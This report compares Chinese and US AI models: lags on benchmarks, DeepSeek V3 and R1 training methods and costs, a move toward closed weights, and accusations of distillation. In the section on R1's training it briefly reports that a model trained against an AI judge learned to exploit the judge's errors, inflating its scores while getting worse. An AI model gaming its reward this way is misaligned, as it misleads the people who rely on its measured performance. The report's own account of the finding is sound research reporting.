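01.AI, founded in 2023 by Kai-Fu Lee, the former head of Google China, looked faster than either. In November 2023 its Yi-34B beat Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had twice as many parameters, on the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. But Llama 2 was far weaker than GPT-4, and Yi used the architecture that Meta had published, so this lag of three and a half months is weak evidence of how far 01.AI was behind the frontier.

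A year later, the company's Yi-Lightning rose above the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on Arena. That was a much better match, since GPT-4o was a leading closed model released five months earlier. But in early 2025, 01.AI stopped training very large models and left that work to richer companies such as Alibaba.

### Larger models from Alibaba and Moonshot

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B came within a point of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the ECI three months after Sonnet's release. Alibaba itself compared the model with Llama 3.1-405B, which had more than five times as many parameters. DeepSeek then took the lead among Chinese developers with V3 and R1, and Alibaba regained it in July 2025 with the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B.

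Moonshot released Kimi K2 in the same month. It had a trillion parameters, about four times as many as Qwen3-235B, but scored four points lower on the ECI, probably mostly because it answered without a long chain of reasoning. Moonshot added long reasoning in K2 Thinking, which CAISI judged the best Chinese model of its time. However, K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads in its first month as R1 had in its first month.

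Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro each have 2.8 trillion parameters, 39 times as many as Qwen2.5-72B, but they don't need 39 times as much computing for each answer. Moonshot uses a mixture-of-experts design, which runs only part of the model for each token. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* puts that part at 104 billion parameters, while Alibaba's older Qwen2.5-72B uses all 72 billion of its parameters for each token.

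### How release-day matches fared in 2026

For every model in the table with both figures, the independent lag is at least as long as the developer's. The difference is largest for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

Z.ai's results for GLM-5.3 put it close to the frontier in agentic coding, ahead of Claude Fable 5 on some benchmarks. But in October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 32 points on version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index, below Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 36. Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag covers only hacking. Tom's Hardware almost certainly reported this same figure as a general gap in intelligence, so its report is not good evidence that the overall lag grew in the autumn.

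Independent testing did confirm K3.1 Pro's best result. Artificial Analysis measured 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, slightly above Moonshot's own figure and the highest score of any model it tested. But K3.1 Pro matched the leading US models only on a narrow range of tasks. Moonshot's own comparison, reproduced in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, shows it 21 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the exam questions of HLE-Diamond and 33 points behind on the coding test ProgramBench.

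The Chinese evaluator SuperCLUE also found US models ahead. In November it gave K3.1 Pro 61.5 points, the highest score of any Chinese model, against 73.6 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 71.8 for GPT-6.1 Sol, according to HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026). The gap therefore cannot be due only to American testers' choice of questions.

The evidence on Qwen4-Max is thinner. Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model* reports coding scores from Alibaba of 75.7 for Qwen4-Max, 75.2 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2 for Claude Opus 5.5. Nobody had independently verified these scores. In Arena's votes on web pages, Qwen4-Max had 1,752 points in late November, about the same as GPT-6.1 Sol's 1,745, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 had 1,820, so voters would be expected to prefer its pages to Qwen4-Max's about 60% of the time. The votes support Alibaba's comparison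 with GPT-6.1 Sol but not its comparison with Claude Opus 5.5, although making attractive web pages is only one part of coding.

TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reported the latest release on 23 November. Z.ai claims that GLM-5.4 performs like models with two to three trillion parameters, but Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* points out that the company published no benchmark results with the announcement. In one early outside test, GLM-5.4 took 431 minutes, compared with 109 for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and used about 15 times as many tokens. Without benchmark scores, matching it to a US model would be a guess.

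### Lambert's explanation

When GLM-5.3 came out, Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, tried to explain how Z.ai came so close to the American companies with far fewer resources. GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion parameters, roughly a quarter as many as K3, and Z.ai built it by giving GLM-5.2 much more post-training.

Lambert thinks timing is probably the largest factor. Z.ai seems to release a model within days of finishing it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic often take months. Chinese developers can spend those months raising their scores. He thinks the American companies very likely have far better models internally.

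He also thinks GLM-5.3 is narrower than its American rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic serve many kinds of customers, while Z.ai can concentrate on the most valuable uses. Z.ai's flagship models at the time could not read images. American data companies have also begun selling training tasks to Chinese laboratories, possibly the same tasks US developers use. He is unsure how large this trade is. He gives much of the credit to Z.ai's skill and the researchers it draws from Tsinghua University, and doubts distillation is the main cause.

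Moonshot's comparison table supports the point about narrowness. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Claude Fable 5.1, released about two weeks later, on the coding test DeepSWE (66.9% to 67.4%), but scored less than half as much on HLE-Diamond (25% to 55%). The argument about timing rests on the same idea as ChinaTalk's two-month correction and is just as hard for outsiders to check.

### New methods and larger scale

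The pairs offer some evidence that Chinese developers copy a new method faster than they match a large increase in scale. They took almost 14 months to match GPT-4, which owed much to its size. R1 came one month after the full release of o1 and about four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models. Claude Mythos Preview is rumoured to have 10 trillion parameters. If scaling01's estimate of its ECI score is right, no Chinese model had matched that score by September, five months after Mythos Preview was announced.

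But only R1 caught up very quickly. Chinese developers took more than nine months to pass OpenAI's o3, which was also a reasoning model. scaling01 thinks Claude Opus 4.5, which began a run of much better agentic models in November 2025, may mark another change of method. Chinese models matched Opus 4.5 in UK AISI's hacking tests after five to seven months.

Another, simpler explanation for GPT-4's long lead is that most Chinese companies were only starting to build chatbots in 2023. They also did not need a model of the same size to match it. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4's score more than two years before the release of Kimi K3, which scaling01 calls the first open-weight model to exceed GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion parameters. K3 came out 40 months after GPT-4. The pattern is plausible, but there are too few pairs here to separate the effect of scale from the effect of a late start.

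### Changes of leader within China

There is much stronger evidence that the lead passed among several companies. DeepSeek set six of the 16 Chinese records on the ECI between May 2024 and July 2026, Alibaba five, Moonshot four and Z.ai one. The record passed from one company to another 12 times. Some of these changes mean little, such as the one between GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, which were only a tenth of a point apart. But CAISI's choice of best Chinese model also moved from DeepSeek to Moonshot and back.

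By late November 2026, which Chinese model ranked highest also depended on the list. Moonshot's K3 was the highest in Arena's general ranking, at 22nd, and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max was the highest for web pages, at ninth. A setback at one company is therefore weak evidence about the country as a whole. Baidu lost its early lead and 01.AI stopped competing, but the other Chinese companies continued.

### The move towards closed models

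Alibaba offers Qwen4-Max only as a service. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) describes this as a break with earlier Qwen flagships. Alibaba did release the weights of Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-235B, but it had already kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025. It still publishes the weights of smaller models, and TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reported the release of one in early December.

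Z.ai's change is more recent. It promised GLM-5.3's weights within two weeks and delivered them, but under a licence that requires a security review from hosting companies with revenue above $10 billion. It gave no date for GLM-5.4's weights, saying only that they would follow once it had finished strengthening the model's security. Until then, customers must pay for a subscription to use the model. This matters to companies such as the bank Revolut, which had 2,000 engineers using GLM-5.3 on its own servers.

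Moonshot added some restrictions but still published K3.1 Pro's weights, 12 days after launch. The published version lacks the cybersecurity training, and companies that sell access to the model and earn over $20 million a year need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Baidu had become more open in June 2025, when it published the weights of Ernie 4.5 after years of keeping its main models closed. Some leading developers have become more restrictive, but there has been no steady national shift.

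Z.ai attributes its delay to security, while Xataka suspects that the company now has a good enough reputation to charge for access. Both explanations could be true. Alibaba says it removed offensive hacking material from Qwen4-Max's training data, which should have made the weights safer to publish, so revenue probably influenced Alibaba's decision too.

The change makes open-weight models a worse stand-in for Chinese ones. On 27 October, eight days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, the best Chinese model was 12 points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best open-weight model was 26 points behind.

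## DeepSeek's V3 and R1 releases and the methods they published

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3's base model, in January 2025. R1 lagged by about a month on the ECI, the shortest lag of any Chinese record. The company described how it trained both models in enough detail to show what the training runs cost, which methods it already had, and what it had to work out after OpenAI introduced o1.

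### How V3 saves computing

Most of V3's savings come from doing less work for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters that uses only 37 billion of them, or 5.5%, for any one token. All but three of its 61 layers contain 257 small networks called experts. One of these experts processes every token. A router scores how well each of the other 256 suits the token and picks the eight that score highest. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by score.

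Routers tend to send too much work to a few experts, which overloads the chips that hold them and leaves other chips idle. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds an adjustable bonus to each expert's score. After every training step, it lowers the bonus for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The bonus affects which experts the router picks but not how much weight their outputs get.

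Because the experts are on many chips, tokens have to move between chips. Without changes, the chips would have spent about as long exchanging data as calculating. DeepSeek therefore sent each token to at most four servers and wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that moves one batch of data while the chips calculate with another. Both changes were especially useful on the Nvidia H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips.

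V3 also needs much less memory when it runs. To produce a new token, a model compares it with every earlier token, using two stored lists of numbers for each earlier token, called a key and a value. Each layer of V3 makes 128 such comparisons in parallel, and each key and value contains 128 numbers. Storing them in full would take 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 instead stores 576 numbers, of which 512 are used to reconstruct the keys and values and 64 are for the token's position. For a text of 128,000 tokens, at two bytes per number, this cuts the memory from about 512 gigabytes to 9. Many other models already shared keys and values between parallel comparisons, so V3's advantage over them was smaller.

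Low-precision training speeds up the calculations themselves. DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. But 8 bits cover only a narrow range, so scaling the numbers to fit one very large value can round small values to zero. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, such as 128 at a time, so that an extreme value affects only its own group. It also moved running totals into a 32-bit format at regular intervals, because the H800 chip's own totals were too imprecise. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

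These savings don't seem to have made the model worse. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3's base model solved 61.6% of MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 49.0% for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which uses eleven times as many parameters per token. DeepSeek had already used and published both the experts and the compressed memory with DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024, so other developers had months to study them before V3.

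### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek calculated its training costs by multiplying GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The R1 figures come from a longer version of Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which DeepSeek prepared for peer review at *Nature*. The original paper gave no cost.

| Stage | H800 GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
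| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero (experimental model) | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making R1's training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

The GPU hours DeepSeek reported for V3 are plausible. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Spread over the reported GPU hours, each chip would have performed about 340 trillion operations per second. The H800 can perform almost 1,000 trillion per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit, so DeepSeek did not need an unusually high share of the chips' maximum speed.

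The dollar figure is easier to misread. DeepSeek states that it covers only the final training of V3 and excludes earlier research and experiments on the architecture, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and chip purchases. The main training used 2,048 H800s for 54 days. Using the same chips for a year at $2 an hour per chip would cost about $36 million, more than six times the published total.

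The $294,000 for R1 understates the cost of developing such a model even more, because it leaves out V3's base model and DeepSeek's earlier experiments on a smaller model. Together, the final runs for V3 and R1 cost about $5.9 million at the assumed price.

*DeepSeek made it even harder for US AI companies to ever* describes R1 as about 27 times cheaper than o1, which matches the ratio of the prices the two companies charge per output token. OpenAI's price could include a large profit margin, so the ratio is weak evidence of what either model cost to train.

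### How R1 learned to reason

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, which learned to reason without any worked examples written by people. The training started from V3's base model and repeated four steps about 10,400 times:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 32 problems, in subjects such as mathematics and coding.
2. A program scores each answer by rule. It compares the result of a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs code on test cases. It also checks that the model has put its reasoning and its final answer in the right places.
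3. The program compares each answer's score with the average for the same problem.
4. An update makes answers that beat the average more likely and the others less likely.

The method is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Shao and colleagues introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), seven months before OpenAI announced o1. If the G answers to a problem get rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

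Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean. Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 2 (wrong) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
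| 3 (wrong) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 (wrong) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The update pushes strongly towards the one correct answer and weakly away from each wrong one. If three of the four had been correct, each correct answer would have had an advantage of only 0.58, so the model learns most from rare successes on hard problems. If all four answers are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

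To keep the model from changing too much at once, the update maximises a limited version of the advantage for each answer:

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β × KL

Here ρᵢ is the probability that the updated model gives the answer, divided by the probability under the model that wrote it. For a good answer, the clip function removes any benefit from raising ρᵢ above 1 + ε. KL measures how far the model has moved from an earlier version, and β sets the penalty for moving. For R1, DeepSeek set ε at 10, a very loose limit, because a tighter one blocked learning from many tokens.

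GRPO's main advantage is that it uses fewer computing resources. The usual method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model of about the same size to predict the reward, while GRPO replaces that prediction with the average reward for a group of answers. Predicting the reward is also hard when a model reasons at length, because the model may later correct what it has written. But in DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics problems, carefully tuned PPO did nearly as well as GRPO, so DeepSeek could probably have built a similar model with the older method by using more computing resources.

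Scoring answers by rule may have been more important. Another AI model can judge answers that no simple program can check, but Guo and colleagues found that the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In one of their experiments, the judge's scores for the model kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. Scoring by rule largely avoids this problem.

### R1-Zero's gains and the comparison with o1

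R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. (The first version of the paper gave 71.0%.) When DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each problem, the score reached 86.7%. The model's answers also became much longer, and words such as "wait" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent, as it increasingly checked and revised its work without having been programmed to do so.

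But R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed English and Chinese, and the model was poor at writing and following instructions. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3's base model and trained it on a few thousand readable examples adapted from R1-Zero's correct answers. It then used reinforcement learning again, trained the model on about 800,000 examples (600,000 on reasoning and 200,000 on other tasks), and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

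The table gives Guo and colleagues' results as percentages. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had difficulty using o1 from mainland China.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 90.2 | 95.9 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
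| SWE-Bench Verified (real software) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and programming contests but scored 17 points lower on factual questions and eight points lower on Aider-Polyglot, a test of editing code. R1-Zero already had nearly all of R1's ability on the AIME. The later training stages mainly made the model more useful for other work, and its Aider-Polyglot score more than quadrupled. On real software tasks, R1 scored only seven points higher than V3. Guo and colleagues attribute this to having done little reinforcement learning on such tasks, because checking the results takes a long time.

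R1's mathematics scores do not seem to come from memorised answers. On the 2025 AIME, which took place after DeepSeek had trained R1, it solved an average of 11.3 out of 15 problems and o1 solved 12.0.

DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, but spent part of that time finishing R1 rather than working out how to build it. The V3 report states that DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning, so some version of R1 already worked in December.

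### What OpenAI had disclosed

OpenAI announced in September 2024 that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason in long chains of thought. It showed that o1 became more accurate with more of this training and with more time to reason. It published a few examples of the model's reasoning but hid the full reasoning from users, and it did not reveal the algorithm, the rewards, the training problems or the size of the model.

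DeepSeek already had the algorithm, GRPO, which it had used in *DeepSeekMath* to train a model with seven billion parameters. There, another model scored the answers, and each answer was limited to 1,024 tokens. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek used a base model almost a hundred times as large, scored the answers by rule, and raised the limit to 32,768 tokens and later to 65,536. OpenAI's announcement probably helped most with the decision to allow longer answers, because it had shown that longer reasoning was worth the extra computation.

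DeepSeek still had to find out which approaches failed. It tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning but found it hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct. It also tried a search method like the one used by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, but language offers far more possible continuations than a board game. Both were popular guesses about how o1 worked, so knowing that R1 needed neither could save other developers months of experiments. Guo and colleagues also reported that their early attempts with small models failed on the AIME and that reinforcement learning began to work well only on larger ones.

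How much DeepSeek learned from the outputs of US models is in dispute, and the company acknowledges that V3's training data included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. One of its experiments suggests that its reinforcement learning method does not depend on copying o1's reasoning. DeepSeek applied the method to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1's release. The resulting model solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve reasoning by itself, although the result is far below R1's 79.8%.

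### What other developers did with the methods

Within a week of R1's release, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, had reproduced its basic method in a project called TinyZero. They taught a model with three billion parameters to solve a number puzzle, using less than $30 of computing. Hugging Face soon began Open R1, an attempt to rebuild the data and training code that DeepSeek had not released. In the longer version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek promises to publish the data but gives only the placeholder "xxx" as the address.

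These projects confirmed that the method worked outside DeepSeek, but TinyZero's number puzzle is far easier than the AIME, and the project did not produce a rival to R1. Another follow-up, by Liu and colleagues, qualified DeepSeek's account by finding that V3's base model sometimes corrected itself even before reinforcement learning, and that GRPO as published tends to lengthen wrong answers. R1-Zero's reasoning may therefore have grown longer partly as a side effect of GRPO's formula, and not only because the model was thinking better.

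For developers with little computing power, R1's outputs were more useful than its training method. Guo and colleagues trained six small Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 examples and published the models' weights. They also applied reinforcement learning to a base model with 32 billion parameters, which then scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME. The same base model scored 72.6% after training on R1's examples, compared with 63.6% for OpenAI's o1-mini.

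The smallest of the six, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9%, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But on GPQA-Diamond's science questions it scored 33.8%, compared with GPT-4o's 49.9%. Small models can copy a way of solving mathematics problems much more easily than broad knowledge.

Large developers used DeepSeek's work too. Moonshot based the architecture of Kimi K2, released in July 2025, closely on V3's. In the United States, Nvidia trained its Llama-Nemotron reasoning models partly on R1's answers and used GRPO for the largest of them. Published methods can therefore help the leaders as well as the followers, and a leader with more chips may gain more from the same improvement. Not every Chinese developer needed R1's training method. Alibaba had already released a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, in 2024, and it scored 50.0% on the AIME.

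### Had DeepSeek caught up, or reached an expected point on the cost curve?

Dario Amodei argued in a January 2025 essay that V3 cost roughly what anyone should have expected to train. DatacenterDynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* quotes his calculation. He said the cost of training a model of a given ability had been falling by a factor of about four a year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should have become three to four times cheaper to train. He judged V3 to be worse than those models by about a factor of two in training effort, so training it for an eighth of their cost would have been normal.

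Amodei wrote in his essay that Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" on training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a figure Willison had not seen before. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, which is consistent with that figure. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was only 5.4 times cheaper, less than the eightfold saving Amodei would have expected. The comparison is rough because Anthropic did not publish a breakdown of its costs.

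The weakest part of the argument is the claim that V3 was worse by a factor of two. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 scored 39% on the 2024 AIME and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 16%, but Sonnet was ahead on real software, 51% to 42%, and on science. V3 scores three points higher on the ECI than the original Sonnet from June 2024. If the two models were equally good overall, the trend would predict a cost only three to four times lower, and V3's cost would have been lower than that prediction by a further factor of 1.3 to 1.8, on the same $30 million assumption. That would be a real achievement, but far smaller than the hundredfold saving suggested by comparisons with billion-dollar budgets.

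Amodei also said V3 was close to US models seven to ten months older, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*. That is more than twice V3's 3.4-month lag on the ECI. He may have counted from when companies trained their models, since Anthropic trained Sonnet nine to twelve months before his essay and released it seven months before. He also had an interest in the question, because he ran a competitor and was arguing for stricter controls on chip exports to China.

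PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports Amodei's claim that DeepSeek's total spending was not so different from that of US AI labs. This claim can't be checked against DeepSeek's published figures, which cover only the final training runs.

Amodei wrote that R1 "essentially replicates" what OpenAI had done with o1, according to notes on his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* replied that R1-Zero was the important result, and asked whether the big labs already knew that reinforcement learning could work without human examples. OpenAI had not published enough for outsiders to tell. Either way, R1-Zero made that finding public, which is what matters for other followers.

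In the essay, Amodei also argued that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new, and spending on it so low, that several companies could briefly produce good reasoning models. He predicted that this would end as spending rose. R1's cost of $294,000 fits his description of an early, cheap stage. China's lag on the ECI then grew, as he had expected, to more than seven months by the end of 2025.

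R1's one-month lag was therefore a poor guide to how far behind Chinese developers would be over the following year. The lag then grew, but it had shortened again by July 2026. Amodei was right that R1 arrived at an unusually favourable moment, but his argument gives less reason to expect rising costs to push followers further and further behind.

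## Distillation as a source of catch-up

A follower can learn from a leader's models as well as from its published methods. Nvidia trained reasoning models partly on answers from DeepSeek's R1, whose licence allows this. OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government accuse Chinese companies of doing the same with US models, whose terms forbid it. Cutting off access would make the lag much longer if Chinese progress depends on those answers, but it might delay Chinese developers by a few months if the answers only save them some time and money.

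### From matching probabilities to copying text

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described knowledge distillation in 2015 as a way to train a small "student" model to match the probabilities of a larger "teacher". A language model gives every possible next token a probability. If the teacher gives token i the probability pᵢ and the student gives it qᵢ, the student's loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is

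loss = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

The loss is high when the student gives a low probability to tokens that the teacher thinks likely, and lowest when its probabilities match the teacher's. Suppose a sentence begins "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%. A student that gives them 50%, 40% and 10% has a loss of 0.74, which falls to 0.38 if it comes to match the teacher exactly. The student learns that Canberra is the answer and that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne.

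Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that outsiders can't use the original method on commercial models, because these return text and not the full list of probabilities. Instead, outsiders collect answers and fine-tune the student to predict each one token by token. Training then treats an answer of "Canberra" as certain, and the student learns nothing from it about the probability of "Sydney". Over many samples the average loss is the same as in the formula, but the student needs far more text to learn the same probabilities. AI developers now usually mean this second method by "distillation".

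A student model learns much more from a worked solution than from a bare answer. If it is trained only on the answer to a competition problem, such as 204, it has just a token or two to predict and can memorise them without learning a method. A solution of 5,000 tokens gives it 5,000 predictions, each a small step from the text before, and many of those steps are useful in other problems. A reasoning model's working also includes failed attempts and checks, which a polished solution leaves out.

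When a developer hides its model's chain of thought, the answers that followers collect for training no longer include the reasoning steps. OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought from the start, Google later stopped showing Gemini's, and Anthropic now gives users a summary of Claude's. In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert says that answers without the reasoning are very hard to train on. Anthropic reports that several Chinese companies got some of the hidden reasoning anyway. Followers can also get complete reasoning from R1 and other open models, so hiding a model's reasoning mainly protects abilities that open models don't yet have.

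### What copying transfers

An early experiment suggested that models trained to imitate another model learned its style much better than its abilities. Gudibande and colleagues, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), fine-tuned open models with up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the resulting models rivalled ChatGPT, but in more specific tests they had closed little or none of the gap with it, except on tasks that the training data covered well.

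R1's small models changed that picture for reasoning. Copying R1's answers raised a 32-billion-parameter model's AIME score far more than reinforcement learning did. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares students of different sizes, with scores as percentages:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
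| Student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH, but on GPQA-Diamond it scored only nine points above the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. The 2023 finding therefore still seems roughly right for broad knowledge, but not for methods of reasoning.

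Several things had changed since 2023. Epoch AI estimates that R1's examples came to about 4 billion tokens, more than 25 times as much text as in the earlier experiment. The examples also contained full reasoning, and the base models were much better. These results can't show which change mattered most.

Anthropic reports, without giving figures, that in its own research distillation from a frontier model helped a student model gain dangerous hacking or biological abilities even when the copied answers contained little about those subjects. If this is right, filtered answers are a less likely reason for Kimi K3's weakness at hacking than The Decoder suggested.

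### The accusations and the replies

When R1 came out in January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek has admitted only that some web pages in V3's training data contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. OpenAI repeated the accusation in a February 2026 memo to a House committee, according to Mahmood's written testimony to the same committee.

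Anthropic published its first counts that month in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which attributes over 13 million exchanges with Claude to the Chinese company MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic wrote that China's rapid advances depended "in significant part" on abilities extracted from US models. In June it accused Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges, according to The News International's *Alibaba's 28.8m exchanges reveal China's AI extraction strategy*.

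The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, are much larger:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
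| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, or just over 200 million with February's 16 million. Anthropic also names SenseTime and MiniMax but gives no counts for them. Not every exchange produced a training example. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and both Z.ai and Xiaomi had Claude grade answers.

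The US government has also accused Chinese developers of distilling American models. In April, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, thought distillation let foreign developers release models that only appear to match American ones. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it, and objected that DeepSeek's published training cost for V3 leaves out the cost of distilled data. At the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot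 of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

The companies have said very little. None of the six responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web, though The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'* reports that Moonshot declined to comment. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) notes that in June Alibaba did not respond even to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

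China's commerce ministry called US accusations about distillation groundless and a pretext for an American monopoly. It described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese developers (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

The ministry is right that US companies use distillation. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American company Thinking Machines legally used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its model Inkling. According to Johnson, the US agencies also accept that distillation is common, but object to what they call its malicious use on an industrial scale. The ministry did not address Anthropic's counts in its reply.

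The weakest accusation concerns Kimi K3. In July, Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop it (Gokce, 2026, *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’*). Several researchers replied that there was no evidence for this (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Fable 5 had come out only five weeks before K3, and Lambert thinks it probably had no effect on K3 or GLM-5.2. Anthropic's September report doesn't support Kratsios's claim either. It links Moonshot mostly to the older Opus models, and the only attempt to distill Fable that it describes is one by Z.ai, which gave up.

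### How much text the exchanges contain

Interconnects assumes roughly 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would put September's 190 million exchanges at 1.9 to 4.7 trillion tokens. The developers of Olmo 3, an open American model, fine-tuned it on about 20 billion tokens of examples. The Chinese companies would have collected 95 to 240 times as much, or 13–32% of the amount of text DeepSeek used for V3's main training.

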